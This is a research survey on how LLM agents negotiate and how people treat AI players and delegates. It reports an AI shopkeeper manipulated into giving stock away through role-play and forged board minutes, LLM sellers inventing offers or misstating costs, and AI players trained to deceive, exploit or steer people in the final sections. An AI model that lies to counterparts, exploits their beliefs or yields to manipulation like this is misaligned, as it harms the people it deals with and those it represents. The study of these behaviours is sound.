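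Inventory risk makes it harder for a retailer to work out their own reservation price. In an example from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a shop sells a product for $60 a unit, and demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10. If the shop orders 40 units, it should expect to sell only about 36, for $2,161, because it has units left over when demand is low and can't sell more than 40 when demand is high. A retailer who assumes all 40 will sell would value the order at 40 × $60 = $2,400, and could pay about $240 more than it is worth.

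Some of the LLM suppliers' advantage may therefore come from retailers' miscalculations, a choice error that need not involve misjudging the AI. Perhaps free conversation let retailers argue that the supplier should compensate them for the risk. Liang and Xu also note that the LLM suppliers had to be given instructions about the lowest acceptable profit to bargain reliably.

### How LLMs make concessions

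The LLMs in Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, did not bargain with the ruthless calculation that people might expect of an AI. Groups of three players took turns proposing swaps of coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, swapping it for a green chip earns the owner 30 cents and the other player 40 cents.

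Qian and colleagues gave the same starting positions to 216 people, to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to a custom program that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and the LLMs up to 62%, but they bargained differently. People proposed swaps that looked fair, and others often refused them. The LLMs proposed cautious swaps that left plenty for the other side, and other LLMs usually accepted them. The Bayesian program made aggressive, self-interested proposals that were frequently refused, yet it achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions.

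Each type of player played only against its own type, so these percentages don't show what would happen if a person played against GPT-4o. The Bayesian program might do worse against people, because it assumes that others will accept any swap that leaves them better off, but people often refuse deals they consider unfair.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues also studied people and LLMs separately. They had each of four OpenAI models play both sides of the house sale 100 times, and compared these negotiations with existing records of people negotiating the same sale.

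| Who negotiated | Typical price, free conversation | Typical price, numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People settled at the midpoint, while two of the models sold at the seller's minimum, giving the buyer the whole $10,000. In free conversation, sellers using GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions, though Shah, Agarwal and colleagues don't give a rate. These disclosures can't fully explain the low prices, because prices were almost the same when the models exchanged only numbers.

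Buyers who expect bluffing could misjudge an AI seller that states its true minimum. If it says the minimum is $225,000, a buyer might assume the real one is lower and insist on $220,000. Believing everything an AI says would also be unwise, because o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people.

Human negotiators often make smaller concessions as they approach their limit, so a counterpart may try to guess the limit from the pattern. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues described these patterns by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

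offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

Here b is half the total distance that the negotiator moves, a sets how quickly the move happens, c sets when it happens, and d is the middle of the range. Most of the movement takes place within about 1.32/|a| turns, so in a negotiation of T turns,

rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|a| × T).

Human buyers scored 0.64 over an average of 5.6 turns, which means they made most of their concessions within about two turns. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.58 as a seller but almost zero as a buyer, which means it conceded throughout when buying. The final prices are better evidence than these scores, which are rough because each side makes only a few offers in five or six turns and the curve has four adjustable numbers.

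Adding details about each side's alternatives and deadlines changed the prices, but often in ways that had little to do with bargaining power. With a full description of the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000 in all six situations that Shah, Agarwal and colleagues tested, including one where the buyer had the advantage. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six. A person who knew only that the seller was an OpenAI model couldn't have predicted which end of the bargaining zone the price would be near.

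LLMs are also susceptible to anchoring by an opening price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, had three older Gemini models buy a camera. When the seller opened at $550 instead of $520, the buyers paid $5 to $15 more. Two of the three paid less when they made the first offer, but the smallest model paid slightly more. A person who thinks a machine will ignore an opening price may therefore make too modest an opening offer.

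### Results from newer models

Most of these models are small or old. Liang and Xu tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in 9,840 negotiations between LLMs. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The three flagship models reached agreement every time and never accepted a contract that lost money for either side.

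The three weakest models agreed to such contracts 19.2% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2% of its deals. One seller agent offered 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. The claim sounded considered, and a buyer who trusted it would not have known that the price was $450 below cost.

The better models' clean record suggests that people can no longer expect an AI seller to lose money through arithmetic errors. It doesn't show whether these models would keep a reservation price secret, because both sides knew the seller's costs from the start.

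Even the strong models divided the profit very differently. When the same model played both sides, buyers received an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Removing free conversation helped buyers with GPT-5-mini, raising their share from 42% to 51%, but helped sellers with the two newer Gemini models.

As in the trust games between chatbots, the prompt mattered more than the model. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, using discount factors like those in the Osaka experiment. For a product that cost $30 to make and retailed for $60, the average wholesale price was about $45 when the buyer was impatient and $37 when the seller was. The price an AI asks can therefore reflect its prompt rather than a judgement about the market.

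### The newsroom shop

A company that lets an AI set prices can overestimate how firmly it will hold a price under pressure. *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) reports that LLM sellers sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by one of its Claude models. The agent, Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

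In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a similar shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, who looked after the shop, wrote about it for the newspaper, and To Vima republished her account. Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stuck to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another cited a company rule that didn't exist and told Claudius to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero.

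Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

Anthropic's second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added another agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. The two agents refused discounts until a reporter showed them forged minutes of a board vote to suspend the chief executive's powers. After some discussion, they accepted the minutes as real and made everything free again.

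The journalists did very little ordinary haggling. Talk usually changes what one side believes about the other's reservation price (the worst price it would accept), but here it changed Claudius's reservation price. Anyone who had taken Claudius's early refusals as final would have paid for snacks that their colleagues later got for free.

Anthropic wanted the journalists to find weaknesses, so the loss doesn't mean the company misjudged its system. Its head of testing also told Stern that this version had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic's customers use. But a shopkeeper who installed the same system to make a profit would just have lost the money.

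Anthropic suspects the trouble came largely from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. Long conversations may have made this worse by crowding out the original instructions. In Anthropic's own offices, adding the chief executive cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items. But the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

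Anthropic got better results from a simpler change, which was to tell Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking either. After the change, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Customers could not tell from the wording that the earlier quotes were little more than guesses.

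Andon Labs has since become more confident. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI was "zero years away" from running a vending machine business. He admitted that an agent can still get overwhelmed when many people ask for things at once. The newsroom was a similar situation, with dozens of people talking to Claudius.

### What believing the first number costs

Suppose an AI seller asks £900 for a used bicycle but would accept as little as £600. A buyer would pay up to £1,000 and, before seeing the asking price, correctly guesses that the seller's minimum is about £600. Assume the AI meets any counteroffer halfway, as long as the resulting price is at least £600.

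| What the buyer makes of the £900 | Counteroffer | Price | Buyer earns | Cost of misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the AI will meet them halfway | £300 | £600 | £400 | £0 |
| Ignores it and offers the guessed minimum | £600 | £750 | £250 | £150 |
| Thinks it is as informative as their own guess | £750 | £825 | £175 | £225 |
| Thinks it is final | None | £900 | £100 | £300 |

In general, if the AI asks A, the buyer's own guess is m, and the buyer gives the asking price a weight of w, the counteroffer is m + w(A − m). The buyer then pays

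w × (A − m)/2

more than if they had ignored the asking price. Shen and Jin's participants behaved as if w were higher for an algorithm than for a person.

The assumption that negotiators meet halfway between their opening offers is a simplification, but not an extreme one. It implies that a $30 change in one side's opening offer moves the final price by $15. In the camera negotiations of Oh and colleagues, such a change moved the price by $5 to $15.

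Treating the price as final can also prevent a deal. A buyer who would pay at most £850 walks away from an asking price of £900, and the two sides lose the £250 they could have shared. The LLMs that Liang and Xu tested took about three rounds on average to reach agreement, so first offers were often not final.

Sometimes the asking price is informative. If the AI's minimum were £800, a buyer who ignored the £900 asking price and offered £600 would be refused. But in a chat, the buyer can usually make a higher offer and lose only a little time. If the AI would have taken £600, a buyer who believes the asking price and pays £900 never finds out, so experience is less likely to correct that mistake.

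Even a buyer who is unsure can work out whether to make a counteroffer. Accepting £900 earns the first buyer £100, and a counteroffer of £600 would earn another £150 if the AI met it halfway. If the AI might instead end the conversation, trying is worthwhile as long as

150 × (chance that the AI gives way) > 100 × (chance that it walks away).

Accepting £900 is the better choice only if the AI is more than one and a half times as likely to walk away as to give way. This assumes the person can return to the original price if nothing changes. In Osaka, where each refusal reduced the value of the points, accepting GPT-5.4's first number was usually right.

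## Penalties for people represented by an AI

A buyer who haggles hard with a company's chatbot takes money from the company, which can usually afford it. But an AI can also be a delegate, making decisions for one person, who may keep whatever it earns. If a proposer would offer someone £5 out of £10 but offers their delegate only £3, that person gets £2 less.

If the delegate accepts the £3, the proposer is £2 richer, so the offer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Caring less about a machine's earnings is harmless when nobody receives them, but a delegate's losses fall on the person it represents. Some people may forget this and treat the delegate as a mere machine. Others may care about the person but misjudge what the delegate will do, which can leave both sides worse off.

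### ChatGPT as a delegate in five games

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment on how people treat an AI delegate whose earnings go to a person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues recruited 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played five two-player games. One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support. In some groups, a random draw determined whether ChatGPT would make that player's decisions, and in others the player could choose to delegate them.

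When ChatGPT's role was disclosed, the other player made two choices for every decision, one to apply if a human had chosen for the partner and one to apply if ChatGPT had. Players saw no results between games. ChatGPT's choices came from a version released in January 2023.

In the ultimatum game, players divided 10 points. In the trust game, each player started with 5 points. The trustor could send 2, which tripled to 6, and the trustee could return any part of that. In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets, and they earned 5 points each if they matched or 2 each if they didn't. The other two games were a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

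| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT | How ChatGPT itself played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Accepted lower offers than people did |
| Lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 | Offered more than people did |
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | Returned little |
| Points returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | Often sent money |
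| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Chose Earth, the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Rarely chose Earth |

All seven differences are statistically significant. Each participant made both decisions, so the differences can't come from comparing different groups of people. However, asking for both answers side by side may have encouraged some participants to give different ones.

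Both beliefs and preferences seem to have changed. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated ChatGPT 2.08 for trustworthiness and cooperation, compared with 2.25 for people. They rated their own concern for equality at 2.99 when ChatGPT decided for the other person and 3.26 when that person decided. As in Karpus and colleagues' experiments, the trustees' behavior is the best evidence that preferences changed. Trustees returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had sent the money, even though a person would receive the money they returned.

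Dvorak and colleagues found no clear sign that a weaker wish to return favours or slights explains the results. But their measure combined the amounts trustees returned with the lowest offers responders would accept. Trustees returned less and responders set higher minimums, so the two changes partly cancelled out. Trustees may still have felt they owed less to someone who hadn't personally decided to trust them.

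### When less cooperation costs both players

Cooperating less with a delegate can raise a player's earnings in one game and lower them in another. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator earned 1. In the stag hunt, each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 1.

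ChatGPT always cooperated in both games. The table shows what happens when the other player defects instead of cooperating with it.

| Game | Change for the player who defects | Change for the person ChatGPT represents | Change in their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | −3 | −7 | −10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever ChatGPT does, so a participant who didn't care about the other person made no mistake by defecting. In the stag hunt, the best response to ChatGPT was to cooperate. Anyone who defected lost 3 points and made the represented person lose 7.

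Participants didn't know that ChatGPT would always cooperate. A participant who believed it would cooperate with probability q could expect to earn an average of 8q + (1 − q) by cooperating in the stag hunt and 5q + 4(1 − q) by defecting. A player who cared only about money should therefore have cooperated if q was above 50%.

Caring about the other person lowers this threshold, but only slightly. In von Schenk and colleagues' model, a player who is ahead puts a weight of β on the other side's earnings. Leaving aside any dislike of being behind, such a player should cooperate if

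q > 3/(6 + 4β).

The threshold is about 41% with their β of 0.35 for people, and 43% with the 0.25 they estimated for machines that earn for a person. A drop in concern of that size would change the decision only for someone whose estimate of q lay between those two figures. Most of the extra defections in the stag hunt were therefore probably belief errors or choice errors. Dvorak and colleagues asked for general ratings of ChatGPT, not predictions in each game, so their data can't show how many were of each kind.

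In the stag hunt, 24% of participants defected even when a human had decided, so not all the defections had to do with AI. The rate was six percentage points higher when ChatGPT had decided, which lowered participants' scores by an average of 0.18 points and the scores of the people ChatGPT represented by 0.42.

Lower trust is less clearly a mistake. A trustor who sends 2 points gains only if more than 2 come back. Participants returned an average of 2.55 points to a human, so trusting a person brought a slight gain. ChatGPT returned little, so people who were more cautious with it may have been right. Their caution still reduced the pair's total points, because sending 2 points creates another 4.

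Offering ChatGPT less in the ultimatum game could also be good strategy, because ChatGPT accepted lower offers than people did. A lower offer that ChatGPT accepts only moves money from the represented person to the proposer. In the coordination game, caring less about the other player can't explain the change, because a match pays both players more. Some participants may have correctly doubted that ChatGPT would pick Earth, but they also had to guess which planet it would pick instead, and most people still picked Earth.

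In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) estimated how much these reactions reduce earnings. They paired participants' choices towards ChatGPT with each other, as if each player thought the other's decision came from ChatGPT. Average earnings were 6% lower than when they paired participants' choices towards humans. The loss was 3.2% in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5% in the trust game, 7.4% in the stag hunt, 8.7% in the coordination game and about 10% in the ultimatum game.

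This method isolates people's reactions by leaving out ChatGPT's play, but it exaggerates some of the harm. In the ultimatum game, people offered slightly less and demanded slightly more, so more deals failed, but ChatGPT would have accepted some of the rejected offers. When Dvorak and colleagues included ChatGPT's actual decisions, average earnings in the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt were higher than without any AI. Only the coordination game had clearly lower earnings for both players.

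### Why people delegate anyway

Participants who could delegate to ChatGPT did so in 38% of decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the other player wouldn't, a small but statistically significant difference. They delegated most often when deciding whether to send money in the trust game (51% openly and 55% secretly) and least often in the stag hunt (24% and 28%). Delegating also saved them from writing a short explanation of their choice, so some may have delegated without expecting ChatGPT to play better.

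People who delegate to an AI can lose money because they misjudge it, as well as because others react to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who defected personally would have earned an average of 8 × 0.56 + 3 × 0.44 = 5.8 points, since 56% of the people they faced would have cooperated. Someone who delegated to ChatGPT, which always cooperated, would have faced 49% cooperation and earned 5 × 0.49 + 1 × 0.51 = 3.0. Only about 0.3 of the 2.8-point difference comes from people cooperating less with ChatGPT. The rest comes from ChatGPT cooperating, which someone trying to maximize their earnings would not have done.

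People didn't treat a delegate significantly worse when its owner had chosen to delegate than when the delegate was assigned at random. They also rated open delegation as fairly appropriate (2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4). These results suggest that they weren't mainly punishing the owner for using ChatGPT.

Letting owners personalise ChatGPT didn't help them either. Owners answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT played as a person with those answers. Participants thought ChatGPT resembled its owner more when it was personalised (1.94 out of 4, compared with 1.54 when it wasn't), but they treated it no better.

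When delegation was hidden, participants behaved as they did towards humans, although they expected other people to delegate often. People represented by an AI therefore have a reason to hide it. Hiding it would often have worked, because the other 647 participants mostly did no better than chance when they tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. The exception was the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. ChatGPT's explanations were more technical than people's, so participants did better in every game except the coordination game when they could also read the reasons given for the decisions.

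### Three players and twelve points

People bargaining with only one counterpart can treat a delegate badly but can't replace it. In the three-player bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, any two players could agree to divide 12 points between themselves and leave the third with nothing. Humans made all the decisions, but the screen labelled some players "AI". Players knew their opponents' labels but not their own, so someone labelled "AI" had no reason to bargain differently except in response to how others treated them.

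Players proposed divisions by moving around a triangular grid, and at least two of them had to stay on the same cell for ten seconds to make a deal. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, one of which counted for payment.

In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned 72.5 pence per round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled "human". The "AI" players were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the "human" players. When included in the deal, "AI" players earned an average of 87.3 pence, while "human" players earned 99.6 pence.

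Godazgar and colleagues divided the gap into a part due to exclusion and a part due to worse terms. If P is the chance of being included and E is the average earnings of those included, then

gap = (difference in P × average E) + (difference in E × average P).

With these figures, exclusion accounts for 4.4 pence of the gap (4.7% × 93 pence) and worse terms account for 10.6 pence (86% × 12.3 pence), or 71%. The total is 15.0 pence instead of 15.4 because this calculation gives every round equal weight. In an earlier experiment by Baranski and colleagues with the same kind of game, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of deals.

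Even when all three players agreed to a deal, those labelled "human" earned about 12 pence more per round. Counting how often people with AI delegates join agreements would miss most of their loss.

The label mattered most when the other two players were labelled "human". The gap was 22 pence in those groups and 12 pence in groups with two "AI" players and one "human". One reason may be that two "human" players tend to choose each other. When a "human" player faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, the partner was the other "human" 63% of the time. When an "AI" player did so, the partner was the "human" 53% of the time, which could be chance.

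### Expectations or moral standing

A player who offers an "AI" less may think that it will settle for less or that it deserves less. Godazgar and colleagues recorded the offers and deals but didn't ask players what share they thought each opponent would accept, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

An expectation of this kind could have been self-fulfilling, even though the "AI" players were people who didn't know their own label. Suppose each player would offer a "human" 4 points and an "AI" 3. Someone labelled "AI" who refuses 3 points from one opponent can expect only 3 from the other. Even holding out for 4 wouldn't help if it took 30 seconds, because 4 points are then worth no more than 3 at the start. The person labelled "AI" would do well to take the 3, and the opponents would conclude that AIs settle for less. The gap in earnings didn't clearly shrink over the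 ten rounds, which is consistent with this explanation but also with a lasting difference in moral standing.

Researchers could measure players' expectations by paying them for accurate predictions of what each opponent would accept. To measure moral standing, they could let one player divide the points without anyone's agreement. If players still gave the "AI" less, expectations about what it would accept couldn't be the reason.

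Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the group might include AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 14.8 pence for delegates and 16.0 pence for independent agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though being a person's delegate should have improved an AI's moral standing.

The description may still make a difference. Godazgar and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of about 7 pence would be large enough to matter, and their test narrowly failed to rule out a change that large (p = 0.051). The 95% confidence interval includes a reduction of 8 pence, about half the gap.

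### Why a human beneficiary helps in some experiments

In other experiments, people were kinder to an AI when its earnings went to a person. They shared more often with it in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment and gave up more money in Ozkes and colleagues' ultimatum game. So it is surprising that Godazgar and colleagues found no clear benefit from calling the AI a delegate.

Godazgar and colleagues' descriptions of the independent agents and the delegates may have been too similar. They described the independent agents as AI trained on human play, so participants could have thought that somebody would profit from them. Their description of the delegates emphasised who had handed over the decisions, and participants had to infer who would be paid. The screen labelled both "AI" throughout the game. Von Schenk and colleagues, by contrast, told some participants explicitly that nobody would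 receive the machine's money.

The type of decision may matter too. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, the decision depended only on how much the participant cared about the machine's earnings. In three-player bargaining, a player also has to guess what the others will accept, and learning that an AI represents somebody may not change that guess. Being generous to one opponent can also mean taking points from another.

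The results for ChatGPT as a delegate conflict less with the human-beneficiary experiments than they seem to. Dvorak and colleagues compared people who decided for themselves with people whose decisions ChatGPT made. A person always received ChatGPT's earnings, so the comparison measured the penalty that remains when there is a human beneficiary, not how much the beneficiary reduces it. Von Schenk and colleagues also found that a small penalty remained when a person received the machine's earnings.

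A better test would use the same bargaining game throughout and tell players whether the AI's money goes to a named group member, to a company or to nobody. If the gap stayed the same in all three versions, concern for the beneficiary probably would not explain it.

### What people consider appropriate for a delegate

People may also hold a delegate to different standards of fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this in two experiments with 2,658 people in the UK and the US. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so their answers show what they thought most people would approve of, which may differ from their own opinions.

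In the British experiment, either a person or an LLM acting for a person divided £10 with someone who had no say. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the LLM chose them, including the equal split, which scored about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. Part of their objection may therefore be to letting an LLM decide at all.

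In the American experiment, participants judged how appropriate it was to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. They thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of £6 or more if it came from an LLM, but they didn't think so for low offers. They had no clear objection to an LLM rejecting offers for the person it represented.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think an LLM shouldn't be too generous with its owner's money. This is plausible, but rejecting the offer is an odd way to protect the owner. If the LLM offers £8 and keeps £2 for its owner, the owner loses the £2 too if the offer is rejected. Participants may instead have seen such an offer as an obvious error that nobody should take advantage of, or they may have felt less obliged to accept a gift from a machine.

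These norms don't match the behavior of Borthakur and colleagues' participants, who refused an AI's bad offers more often than a human's and its generous offers less often. Those participants responded to repeated offers on their own behalf, while Niszczota and Antoniou asked about a single offer to somebody else. The ratings also concern what a delegate should do, not how generous people think they should be towards one, so they can't explain why proposers offered ChatGPT less.

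### Punishing people who use an LLM

Some people will pay to punish a person for using an LLM, even when the LLM has done nothing to them. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports an experiment in which workers counted emojis in five pictures and earned a bonus of up to £1. Some could look up an LLM's answer to each picture. Later, 491 other people received 40 pence each and could spend some of it to destroy workers' bonuses. Every penny they spent destroyed 5 pence, and they gained nothing.

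All the workers they judged had answered everything correctly, so the only difference was how they had done it.

| Pictures for which the worker used the LLM | Share of the bonus destroyed, use observed | Share of the bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 36% | 32% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to an LLM. Some people will apparently destroy a stranger's money for no obvious reason, so only about 26 of the 36 pence taken from the heaviest users can be attributed to their LLM use. Destroying 36 pence cost a participant only about 7 pence. Each participant also judged workers at every level of use, which may have encouraged them to scale their punishments. Participants who regularly used LLMs themselves increased the punishment less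 as workers' use rose.

The participants knew what the LLM had done and that its answers were right, so they weren't misjudging the AI. They probably thought the workers hadn't earned the money, since they also rated workers who used the LLM more as lazier and less competent.

Workers who said they hadn't used the LLM lost only about 2 pence more than workers whom the experimenters had observed not using it. Participants may have doubted the workers' own reports, even though these could have been true. At high levels of use, workers who reported it themselves lost less than those the experimenters had observed, perhaps because participants gave them some credit for honesty.

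The harsh treatment of LLM users seems to contradict Dvorak and colleagues' finding that people who chose to delegate to ChatGPT were treated no worse than people who were assigned it by chance. The source of the money may explain the difference. The emoji counters received a bonus for work, so those who used the LLM seemed to be paid for work they hadn't done. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, the experimenters supplied the money, and delegating saved players little work. If this is right, people who send an AI to negotiate their salary may meet less resentment than people who have an AI do their job.

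## How an AI player can profit from being misjudged

The person an AI represents loses money when the other side expects the AI to settle for less, but can profit when the other side expects it to be tougher than it is. An AI that could predict these expectations could choose its moves to take advantage of them, or try to create the expectations that would earn the most money.

### The gain from a wrong belief

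Suppose an AI plays s, and a person gives their best response, b, to what they believe it will play. If v is the AI's earnings, an AI that can predict b will choose the s that makes v(b, s) as large as possible. It may also be able to change the belief. If a false impression moves the person's response from b to b′, the AI gains

G = v(b′, s) − v(b, s).

In the earlier purchase example, a buyer who thought the seller's minimum price started at 80 instead of 60 offered 90 instead of 80. An AI seller that would accept 60 therefore gains 10 by creating that belief.

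An AI seller can profit from a buyer's mistake only if it predicts the buyer well, the mistake lasts until the buyer pays, and the buyer has no safe alternative. Prediction matters because exaggerating its minimum price drives some buyers away. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 60 and 100. A buyer who values the good at v and thinks the minimum lies between L and 100 offers (v + L)/2, but makes no offer if L is above v.

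| Where buyers think the minimum starts | Buyers who make an offer | AI's average earnings per buyer, above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 73 | 67% | 13.3 |
| 80 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 25% | 8.1 |
| Just below each buyer's own value | 100% | Almost 20 |

An AI that gives every buyer the same impression can raise its earnings by at most a third, and it loses money if it exaggerates too much. An AI that knew each buyer's value could almost double its earnings.

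### Algorithms that found weaknesses but earned little

In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2002) had people play two simple games against learning algorithms. In each game's only equilibrium, both players choose between two moves at random, in fixed proportions. People played each other for 23 rounds, and then an algorithm secretly replaced each person's opponent. The algorithms scored each move on past results and chose higher-scoring moves more often.

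When people chose one move too often, the algorithms usually shifted towards the best response. But against people, the algorithms never earned significantly more than human players in the same role did, and in two of six comparisons they earned significantly less.

A machine earns little if it responds only weakly to a person's bias. Suppose it plays heads or tails, winning £1 if it matches the person's choice and losing £1 if it doesn't, and the person chooses heads 60% of the time. If the machine always chooses heads, it earns an average of 20 pence per round. If it also chooses heads 60% of the time, it earns only 4 pence per round, or £8 over 200 rounds, which is hard to tell from luck.

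An AI player that responds more strongly to a person's moves may become easier to beat. Shachat and Swarthout describe earlier experiments in which people beat algorithms that always chose the best response to the person's past moves. Following that rule probably made the algorithms easy to predict.

Newer models are much better at finding patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four LLMs played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs that 411 people had faced in an earlier experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed rules, largely because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

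Wang and colleagues also looked for short computer programs that could predict each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent chose each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move the opponent tended to play after each of its previous moves, which may explain why Gemini learned faster.

The LLMs didn't play against people, who are probably harder to predict than a program that follows its rule 90% of the time. People can also protect themselves by choosing at random. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random choices earn two-thirds of a point per round on average, whatever the opponent does.

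### AI trained on models of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI players to steer people. The researchers recorded people's choices in a task and trained a neural network to predict them. An AI then practised on this network, learning by trial and error which moves produced the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Finally, the researchers tested the AI on new people.

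In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice could earn them a cent. The AI had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, but it could decide when. It steered people to a target square 70% of the time, though equal rewards might suggest 50%. In simulations, it tended to place the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person rarely saw them.

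The AI's success depended on having the right model of its opponent. An AI trained to steer a standard learning algorithm got simulated people to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI trained on human choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues also built AI trustees for a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them. The AI received triple the investment and repaid 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that amount. The researchers trained one AI to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

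The profit-seeking AI, which faced 209 people, earned significantly more than the fair AI or a trustee that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sometimes repaid 75% to encourage them.

An AI can profit from being generous early. Suppose a person invests 10 units, which are tripled to 30. Repaying 50% of that instead of 25% costs the AI 7.5 units. If this makes the person invest 2 more units in each later round than they otherwise would, and the AI keeps 75% of the tripled amount, the AI earns an extra 2 × 3 × 0.75 = 4.5 units per round. It therefore gains overall if at least two rounds remain.

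The AI's profit is a poor measure of people's losses, because most of the money comes from the experimenter. Someone who invests all 20 units and gets back 25% of the tripled amount ends the round with 15, a loss of 5, while the AI earns 45. We also can't tell from the AI's higher earnings what people believed. Some may have trusted it too much, while others may have expected it to stop repaying and hoped to stop investing first.

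*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to an AI assistant that tried to harm its team. Each of 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions. After discussing their answers, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant based on whom they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to those who were right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose when to lie, and when it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the team's most accurate member.

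An assistant that used a neural network to predict the students' trust lowered scores significantly, while one that used a simpler psychological formula had no clear effect. This again suggests that good prediction matters. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done much of the damage.

But Musaffar and colleagues measured the harm by comparing each team's later rounds with its first ten, and no team had an honest assistant throughout. Some of the damage may have come from the assistant's lower accuracy rather than the timing of its lies.

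### Steering shoppers

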